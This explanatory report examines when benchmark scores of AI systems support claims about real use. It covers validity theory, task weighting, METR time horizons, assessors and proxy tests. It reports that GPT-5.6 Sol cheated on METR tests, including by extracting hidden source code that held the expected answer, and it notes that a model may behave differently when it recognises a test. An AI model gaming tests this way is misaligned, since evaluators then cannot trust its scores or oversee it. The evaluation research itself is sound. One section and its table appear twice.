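# When behavioural tests of AI systems can be trusted, and under which operating conditions

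## What is a behavioural evaluation, and what makes one valid?

A behavioural evaluation is a test that scores what an AI system writes or does, without looking at its internal workings. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, marks each response, and usually averages the marks into an aggregate score. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with its marking rule. Many benchmarks test large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software.

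Aggregate scores influence which models companies adopt and how governments regulate them. People who use these scores nearly always want to know how the system will behave outside the test. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with tests of people, and discussed it as a question of validity.

### From a task set to a published score

GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school mathematics that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021. It consists of word problems like this one: a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 31, so how many remain? An evaluator sends the model each problem with instructions. A program extracts the final number from the reply and scores it 1 if it exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The published score is the mean of these ones and zeros, so a mean of 0.95 is reported as 95%.

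The score, 0.95, records how this model did on these problems under these instructions, and there is little to dispute in it unless the marking was wrong. The claim is what someone concludes from the score, such as that the model can solve grade-school word problems, that it can reason, or that it can handle a firm's invoices. Each claim concerns an operating regime, which is the set of conditions in which a system runs (the kinds of input, the instructions, the tools, the length of a session, the stakes, and the scale of use). The regime that a claim is about is its target regime. For the invoice claim, the target regime is an accounts office with badly scanned documents and three currencies, which is very different from a page of school problems.

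In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judged GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but wanted more clarity when the same score is interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

A little notation makes the gap between score and use exact. Let x stand for a task, c for the conditions under which the model attempts it, and s(x, c) for the mark, somewhere from 0 to 1. (If the model answers differently from run to run, let s be its average mark.) The test draws its tasks and conditions from some distribution P. The published score S is a mean over the n items that the evaluator happened to use, and it estimates an expected value:

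S = (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ, cᵢ) ≈ E_P[s]

The accounts office draws its tasks from a different distribution, Q. It may also care about something other than the mark. Call that u(x, c), which might be 1 if the right invoice reaches the right customer and 0 otherwise. So the claim about use concerns E_Q[u], and the score misses it by

S − E_Q[u] = (S − E_P[s]) + (E_P[s] − E_Q[s]) + (E_Q[s] − E_Q[u])

The bracket S − E_P[s] is sampling error, which depends on which items happened to go into the test and shrinks as items are added. The bracket E_P[s] − E_Q[s] comes from distribution shift, the difference between the test's mix of tasks and the office's mix. Adding more items from P does not reduce it. The last bracket, E_Q[s] − E_Q[u], is the average difference, over the office's tasks, between the mark and what the office wants.

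Statisticians have good tools for sampling error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its "generalized accuracy", which the trade outlet Executive Gov reported covers a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is still limited to similar questions, so going from P to Q takes some further argument.

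Suppose 70% of the office's tasks are like those in the test, where the model scores 95%, and the other 30% are of a kind the test didn't include. The model's accuracy at the office could then be anywhere from 66.5%, if it fails every unfamiliar task, to 96.5%, if it gets them all right. The test score alone can't narrow that range. Narrowing it requires measuring the model on the unfamiliar tasks, or finding a reason to think its accuracy on them is similar to its accuracy on the familiar ones.

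### Validity belongs to the claim

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century held a narrower view of validity, as a fixed property of a test that a statistic could express. They gave the test, measured some outside criterion and computed the correlation between the two. This method requires a criterion, and there is no universally accepted one for anxiety or intelligence. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what requirements tests should meet before publication.

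*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) came out of that work and sets out four kinds of validity study. Investigators study predictive validity by comparing scores with an outcome measured later, and concurrent validity by comparing them with an outcome measured at about the same time. They establish content validity by showing that the test items are a systematic sample from a defined universe of items. They study construct validity when they want to read the score as a measure of some attribute (the "construct") that no criterion or universe of items fully defines.

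Their example is a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible. X might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a financial threat should give different results, which an experimenter can check.

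Anne Anastasi wrote in 1950 that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl answered that a counsellor must forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation, and can do so only by way of some general attribute. An evaluator who has to predict how an AI system will behave in a new regime is in the same position. Such reasoning can be sound when a theory connects the different measurements. Physicists, for example, speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, though they measure the two by quite different operations. But the theory must be tied to observations, and Cronbach and Meehl held that an investigator who keeps getting negative results has to give up the claim that the test measures the attribute.

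What needs validating, then, is the interpretation: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built a unified theory on this. Scores depend on the items, on the persons responding and on the context, he argued, so whether their meaning carries over to other groups and settings is a permanent empirical question. He had already called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none" in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990). The joint standards of the American professional bodies for testing tie validity to claims in the same way. Their definition, which Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes, concerns how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. (Messick also folded the social consequences of testing into validity, and some specialists thought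 this overburdened the concept. That dispute leaves the point about claims untouched.)

### Construct, external and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Messick calls this generalizability, and uses the "external aspect" of validity to mean the correlations between a test and other measures. Predictive validity is how accurately a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

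BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, illustrates a failure of construct validity. One of its items states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable". A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Suppose that BBQ rankings stayed the same when the items were reworded, and that they predicted which models would misread the fewest customer letters. Desai and colleagues tested neither, but the score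 would then be useful and have external and predictive validity. It still wouldn't show that a higher-scoring model is less biased. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

External validity can fail even when other kinds of validity hold. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on past papers may fairly measure its skill at competition problems and predict its score on next year's paper. But the result may not generalise to problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

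A test can measure medical knowledge accurately, with results that hold up across wordings, specialties and countries, and still lack predictive validity. Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how much its doctors' diagnoses will improve once they can consult the model. That depends on what the doctors think to ask and whether they believe the answers, so the most knowledgeable model may not be the one that helps most. Predictive validity can also fail when every model scores 97% or 98%, because the scores can't be used to tell the models apart. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely outscored the median one.

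Of the three, construct validity has the most known problems. Messick sorted their causes into two kinds. A test can leave out part of the property it is meant to measure, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to that property. Data from Desai and colleagues clearly show the second cause. In a subset of their benchmarks, a shared answer format (such as multiple choice, or free text that another model marks) was a better predictor that two benchmarks would rank models alike than a shared subject was, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. They also found that "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. This might reflect the models as much as the tests, since the analysis doesn't remove any general ability that raises a model's scores on everything.

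Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from a loose background concept, such as "reasoning", to an instrument for measuring it. In their framework, researchers first turn the background concept into an explicit, systematized one.

### How regimes differ

A test can differ from actual use in at least six ways. The most obvious is the mix of inputs, as with the large numbers missing from AIME.

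The instructions and tools a model is given also affect its score. The GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues would rather build such tools into the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on each evaluator's set-up. The layout of a request matters too. Desai and colleagues gave their models questions without worked examples, whereas an earlier project, HELM, had included a few. On ten benchmarks that the two projects shared, the rankings agreed fairly well (mean correlation 0.74). On four others, where models answered in free text and a program looked for an exact match, the correlation was 0.25. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so these are rough figures.

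All 56 benchmarks also consist of single exchanges, whereas a person at work may keep one session going all afternoon. Desai and colleagues left out longer tasks to save compute.

The stakes also differ, since a wrong answer usually has no consequences in a test but may send money to the wrong account in real use. People's scores can change with the purpose of a test. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that compared the directions "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". An AI system may likewise act differently if it treats a situation as a test.

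The number of uses matters because tests are small. A fault that occurs independently once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a 1,000-item test, but it will occur about a hundred times over a million uses.

Last, developers who compete on a benchmark are under pressure to score well, so they favour techniques that raise its score. Its questions can also leak into the text on which they train their models. Performance dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of leakage. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Gulliksen, argue that a test remains a valid measure of ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but is a poor test if coaching improves only the score.

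A test result's range of validity is the set of operating conditions under which it predicts the system's behaviour within a stated error. To find that range, an evaluator has to vary the conditions deliberately or know enough about the system to say which ones make no difference.

### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues checked how far benchmark makers attend to any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522. In a trial on 50 articles, the model had wrongly excluded one of the nine relevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 articles and kept 445. They then answered the same questions about each paper: what phenomenon its authors set out to measure, which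 tasks and scoring rule they used, and what they concluded. Two people independently coded 46 of the papers, which gives some indication of how reliable the answers are.

| What the reviewers recorded | Share of papers | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | 54% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 32% |
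| Takes items only from readily available datasets | 12.3% | 38% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | 59% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

Roughly half of the definitions concern phenomena that researchers define in conflicting ways, "harmlessness" being one. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere.

The agreement column shows that the two reviewers agreed barely more often than chance on whether a paper defines its phenomenon, so the 78.2% calls for some caution. The 31.2% also looks too high, because it seems to include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers classed as realistic in themselves. Only 23 benchmarks, about 5% of the sample, come with a comparison to results from a more realistic setting. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

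The reviewers judged that 435 benchmark papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and that 18 did not. Two reviewers agreed on this question 93% of the time. The problems are instead loose definitions, thin evidence, and perhaps how other people later interpret the scores.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon and say what they exclude from it; control for unrelated skills, such as producing a required answer format; sample items to represent the whole space of tasks; and report the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should also check for leaked questions and keep some items secret, attach uncertainty estimates to scores, study models' errors, and justify the chain of decisions from phenomenon to claim. GSM8K does well on several of these, with newly written problems and results over repeated runs, but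 poorly on others, since it includes no error analysis and has no secret items.

Most of the review's advice concerns construct validity. A benchmark maker could follow all of it without ever comparing a score with an outcome in the target regime, because the checklist includes justifying real-world relevance but not measuring it.

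## What does an average score hide?

An aggregate score depends on the mix of tasks in the test as well as on the model. Suppose the tasks fall into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of the test that kind k makes up, and rₖ the model's success rate on that kind. The score is then a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

S = Σ wₖ rₖ

Test designers determine how much each kind of task counts towards the average score when they collect the items, often without meaning to. Someone who sees only that score can't tell a model that is fairly good at everything from one that is excellent at common tasks and very poor at rare ones.

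### How the mix can change the winner

Suppose model A does slightly better than model B on routine tasks and much worse on unusual ones.

| | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Score if 90% are routine | Score if 50% are routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.0% | 85.0% |

A leads by half a point on the first mix and B leads by 17.5 points on the second, though neither model has changed. If q is the share of unusual tasks, A's lead is 5 − 45q percentage points, which reaches zero at q = 1/9. So A will give a firm more successes only if fewer than about 11% of the firm's tasks are unusual. Many firms don't know whether their own share is 5%, where A leads by 2.75 points, or 20%, where B leads by 4.

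## What does an average score hide?

An aggregate score depends on the mix of tasks in the test as well as on the model. Suppose the tasks fall into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of the test that kind k makes up, and rₖ the model's success rate on that kind. The score is then a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

S = Σ wₖ rₖ

When test designers collect the items, they set how much each kind of task counts toward the average score S, often without meaning to. Anyone who sees only S can't tell a model that is fairly good at everything from one that is excellent at common tasks and very bad at rare ones.

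### How the mix can change the winner

Suppose model A does slightly better than model B on routine tasks and much worse on unusual ones.

| | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Score if 90% are routine | Score if 50% are routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.0% | 85.0% |

A leads by half a point on the first mix and B leads by 17.5 points on the second, though neither model has changed. If q is the share of unusual tasks, A's lead is 5 − 45q percentage points, which reaches zero at q = 1/9. A firm would therefore get more successes from A only if fewer than about 11% of its tasks are unusual. Many firms don't know whether their share is 5%, where A leads by 2.75 points, or 20%, where B leads by 4.

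A's score drops by 0.55 of a point for every extra percentage point of unusual tasks, and B's by only 0.1. A model with the same success rate on every kind of task would get the same score on any mix of them. How far a score can move when the mix changes therefore depends on how much the model's success rates differ between kinds of task, which the average doesn't show.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with real data. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, averaged 62% on nearly 3,800 questions whose main difficulty was knowledge of natural science. About 700 of them were at the hardest level. If the test repeated those 700 questions 500 times each, the average would fall below 40%, even though the model's success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

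Reweighting a score to suit a new target regime is legitimate only if the rate within each kind stays fixed. Repeating the same questions guarantees that, and moving to a new workplace doesn't. Write vₖ for the share of kind k in the workplace and rₖ′ for the model's success rate on that kind there. The error from distribution shift then splits in two:

E_P[s] − E_Q[s] = Σ (wₖ − vₖ) rₖ + Σ vₖ (rₖ − rₖ′)

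Reweighting removes the first sum but does not change the second. The second sum might be large if, for example, the "unusual" tasks were oddly formatted invoices in the test but are handwritten receipts in Portuguese in the office. It can also be large if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which no pooled score can reveal. Whether the rates stay fixed also depends on what caused the mix to change.

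Dividing the tasks into narrower kinds makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer tasks in each. If a test of 1,000 tasks includes 100 unusual ones, A's 40% score on those has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. This makes A's overall score uncertain by about 1 point either way when unusual tasks carry a tenth of the weight, but by about 5 points when they carry half, because half the score then depends on only 100 tasks.

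### Long tasks and accumulated errors

A score also depends on how many steps each task takes. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task correctly is then pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable per step would complete about 90% of 10-step tasks correctly, but only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

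Small differences on short tasks can therefore become large ones on long tasks. If two models score 99% and 99.9% on single steps, the first succeeds about 37% of the time over 100 steps and the second about 90%.

Benchmark makers can use the same effect to make a test harder. Zhou and colleagues give the example of combining ten simple additions into one exercise and marking it correct only if all ten are right. The arithmetic is no harder, but the score drops because there are more chances to make a mistake. They call this amalgamation and warn that it leads people to underestimate what a model can do.

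The pⁿ calculation underestimates success when a model can repair its mistakes. A model that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If it catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. There is some evidence that repair matters in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines how long a task models can manage. It attributes recent gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

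Errors are also not always independent. If a model misreads the instructions in 1% of sessions, gets every step of those sessions wrong, and makes no errors in the rest, its success rate is 99% both per step and over 100 steps. Errors that cluster like this reduce success on long tasks less than independent errors with the same average. But a model may also become less accurate as a session fills up with earlier work, and then a rate measured on short tasks is too optimistic for long ones. Evaluators therefore need to run 100-step tasks to find out how well a model does on them.

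### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known measurements, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, do include long tasks, and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the chance of success against the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages. Both describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, since it is usually several times faster than a person.

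A model can handle longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at a higher one. METR gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If every minute of a task carried an equal risk of fatal error, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and the 99% horizon 2 minutes, though these two figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The model could therefore be given two-hour tasks by a programmer who can discard half of its attempts, but not by a payroll department.

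Equal risk describes GPT-5 poorly. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When tasks of the same length differ this much, the curve is flatter than equal risk would make it, because there are also some shorter tasks that the model cannot do. The 80% horizon should then be even shorter than 44 minutes. These differences also make "50% at two hours" a poor guide to any particular two-hour task.

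METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher reliabilities to follow them, though this is an extrapolation.

The estimates for recent models are much less certain than the one for GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, so a handful of results determine the top of the curve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

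With so few long tasks, the marking rule can affect the result more than the model does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

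The choice of tasks raises the weighting problem again. METR (2026) wrote that updating its suite to the version behind these figures had shown how important it is to define which distribution of tasks it wants to measure. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The people METR timed had no more background than a new hire, so an experienced employee may finish a two-hour task much faster.

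METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A model's overall standing would look quite different if the suite included many tasks like this than if it included none.

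### Correct on average, or correct where expected

If people could tell in advance which third of the two-hour tasks GPT-5 always completes, they could rely on it for those and do the others by hand. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that this kind of foresight should take priority over raising the average. They contrast three aims for an AI system. It could be provably correct on every input, which is no longer feasible for general-purpose systems; probably correct, meaning valid on average; or predictably valid, meaning people know beforehand where it will succeed.

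They illustrate the difference with six imaginary self-driving cars, all of which complete 62.5% of journeys safely. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and those of C and D on both. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either condition. A passenger with a map and a weather forecast could use A or B quite safely by avoiding the trips on which they are likely to fail, but could not tell which trips in E or F would be safe.

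To measure this, Zhou and colleagues train or choose a second predictor, an "assessor", which forecasts the chance that the AI system will succeed on a given case. They score the forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A system's unpredictability is the lowest expected score that any assessor in some permitted family can reach:

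unpredictability = min over assessors p̂ of E[(p̂(x) − v)²]

Here x describes the case and v is the outcome. Someone who knows only the average has to forecast 0.625 for every journey, which gives a Brier score of 0.234 for all six cars. If windingness fully determined A's failures, an assessor that used it would reduce A's Brier score to zero. The result depends on which assessors are allowed, because a system whose outcomes a simple formula predicts badly may be predictable with a better formula.

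Predictability alone doesn't make a system useful, since a system that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. (Puzzlingly, the paper gives a predictability of 20% for a program that sends complaints to one of five departments at random, though a forecaster who always said "wrong" would be right about 80% of the time.) The paper therefore also defines a validity envelope, a set of conditions in which the success rate stays above one threshold and the forecasting error stays below another. This is close to a range of validity for the system itself.

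Real systems are partly predictable in this sense. In a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated space, forecasting every outcome from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered it to 0.176, and adding three facts about the task, including the reward's size and distance, lowered it to 0.154. In another experiment, researchers used an assessor to screen data-formatting tasks before giving them to versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. By rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

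Users seem to make such forecasts poorly without help. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people lost trust in an AI system after it failed a question they found easy, and trusted it too much after it answered a hard one. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

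An assessor needs to know something about each task, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of fog is for a language model. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the preprint with the Llama example, proposes 18 general-purpose rubrics, each of which rates a task from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven concern general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two rate how uncommon the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

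GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people who had settled their differences by discussion (an average of 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good). The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they kept only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on that scale is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

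The ratings can explain some confusing scores. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the OlymMATH benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard half. All of these are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning lie between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 in these three, whereas a typical hard OlymMATH problem requires about 4 and sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark that requires less reasoning than easy OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

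Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each language model to predict its result on each question from the question's 19 ratings. They evaluated the assessors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect assessor scores 1. One that forecasts the model's average accuracy for every question scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, even if that average is exactly right for the whole test.

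The assessors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the training data, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. The forecast probabilities stayed close to the observed success rates, with average gaps of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points in those three conditions. An alternative assessor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks and much further on withheld benchmarks. So the ratings seem to reflect something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another.

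At an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor ranks the success below the failure in about one out of four pairs containing one of each. The preprint reports that AUROC fell most on withheld benchmarks for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The drop was 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and 0.01 to 0.06 for the others, which is a concern for anyone applying the method to newer reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the data, including a shortage of very hard questions. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

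The claim that ability scores are independent of the test's mix holds if questions with the same ratings are equally hard for the model wherever they come from. This is the fixed-rate assumption again, with each demand level treated as a kind of question. The results on withheld benchmarks are the best available check, and they suggest that the assumption is roughly but not fully true. They cover only text questions from published benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues left out images and robotics, and they think that tasks in which a model acts over many steps may need better automatic marking before anyone can rate its performance in the same way.

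## When can a cheap test stand in for an expensive one?

Evaluators often look for a proxy test, a cheaper test to run in place of a costly one. Proxies are most in demand for agentic tests, in which a model works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimated the costs of testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task from SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to repair a real bug in a software project, costs $1.19. A question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, costs $0.006, about 200 times less. Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once on one model would cost about $595.

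The cost of testing adds up when a developer wants to score every saved version of a model during training, or when a leaderboard covers dozens of models. Agentic tests also need special software environments, and a run can take days.

One way to save money is to run fewer of the same tasks. This leaves the test's distribution of tasks, P, unchanged but adds sampling error. Another way is to ask the model different, cheaper questions and use its answers to predict its score on the expensive test. This requires a stable relation between scores on the two tests, which evaluators have to estimate from models that have taken both.

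### Running fewer of the same tasks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly 30,000 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs AI agents on nine benchmarks. The results cover 54 models (counting each reasoning setting of a model separately) and 1,117 tasks, from web searches to programming contests. The full set of runs costs more than $47,000.

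To see how much of this was necessary, they drew a few tasks at random from each benchmark and recalculated every model's average from those tasks alone, weighting each benchmark equally. They compared the new ranking with the one from all the tasks, and repeated the draw 500 times.

| Tasks per benchmark | Mean rank correlation with full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in rank | Cost saving |
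|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 76% | 5.1 places | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

Fifteen tasks are far too few to measure a model's success rate on one benchmark. If the rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either way. Ranking models takes fewer tasks because every model gets the same ones, so an unusually hard draw lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order. Even so, at 15 tasks per benchmark, models moved four places on average, and about one draw in six put a different model first. A subset of this size can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose between closely ranked models.

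The 0.932 is also somewhat inflated, because the full ranking includes the sampled tasks. AssistantBench, one of the nine benchmarks, has only 33 tasks, so a sample of 15 is nearly half of it, and any luck on those 15 affects both rankings.

Hardy and colleagues warn that agreement with the full ranking shows only that the subset has kept the information in it. The full ranking may itself be invalid. One reason to worry is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. A model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. For each benchmark, they estimated how reliably it would rank models across new tasks and scaffolds of similar kinds:

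reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_e/(n_T n_S))

Here σ²_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, σ²_MT measures how much a model's relative standing depends on the task, σ²_MS measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ²_e is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are n_T and n_S. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_T, so it leaves the scaffold term σ²_MS/n_S unchanged.

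The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised it by less than 0.10 on any of them. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. A subset of that benchmark's tasks could reproduce the full ranking almost perfectly, but a different scaffold could still overturn both rankings. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The problem disappears for someone choosing a complete system, meaning a model together with its scaffold, because the reliability of those rankings was at least 0.93 on every benchmark.

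The full ranking also agreed only moderately with four outside agent benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. The mean τ was 0.46 with simple average scores and 0.79 with estimates that account for the effects of benchmark and scaffold, though each comparison used only 6 to 20 shared models.

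For claims about agentic work in general, a test is projected to be more reliable if it takes a few tasks from each of many benchmarks than if it takes the same total number from one. The projected reliability is 0.75 with nine benchmarks and 0.44 with one. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71.

### Predicting an agentic score from other questions

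Song and colleagues replaced the agentic tasks altogether. They had results for 14 models on four agentic benchmarks and on more than 44,000 questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks. The agentic benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, where bug reports include images; SWT-Bench, where the model writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, whose research questions often require web browsing.

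PACE first sets one model aside. For each cheap question, it then computes the rank correlation between the other 13 models' scores on that question and their average scores on the agentic benchmark. The question's relevance is the absolute value of this correlation, so a question that the better agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right.

PACE also computes each question's leverage, which is high if the question contributes a lot to the main patterns in how models' marks vary across the whole pool. (It finds these patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a large table in a few dimensions.) It then makes a "local" list of the questions with the highest relevance and a "global" list of those with the highest product of relevance and leverage. Together the lists hold 100 different questions.

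Next comes the prediction. For each list, PACE fits a linear formula that turns a model's marks into a predicted agentic score, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error over the 13 models. Thirteen models can't determine 100 separate weights, so the method compresses the marks into a few dimensions and discourages large weights. It also resamples the agentic tasks 300 times, which makes the weights depend less on the particular tasks in the benchmark. The final prediction averages the two formulas:

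ŷ = λ ŷ_local + (1 − λ) ŷ_global

where λ, between 0 and 1, is tuned for each benchmark. The researchers apply the result to the model that they set aside, and repeat the whole procedure for each of the 14. A similar formula predicts which of two models will score higher.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
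| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

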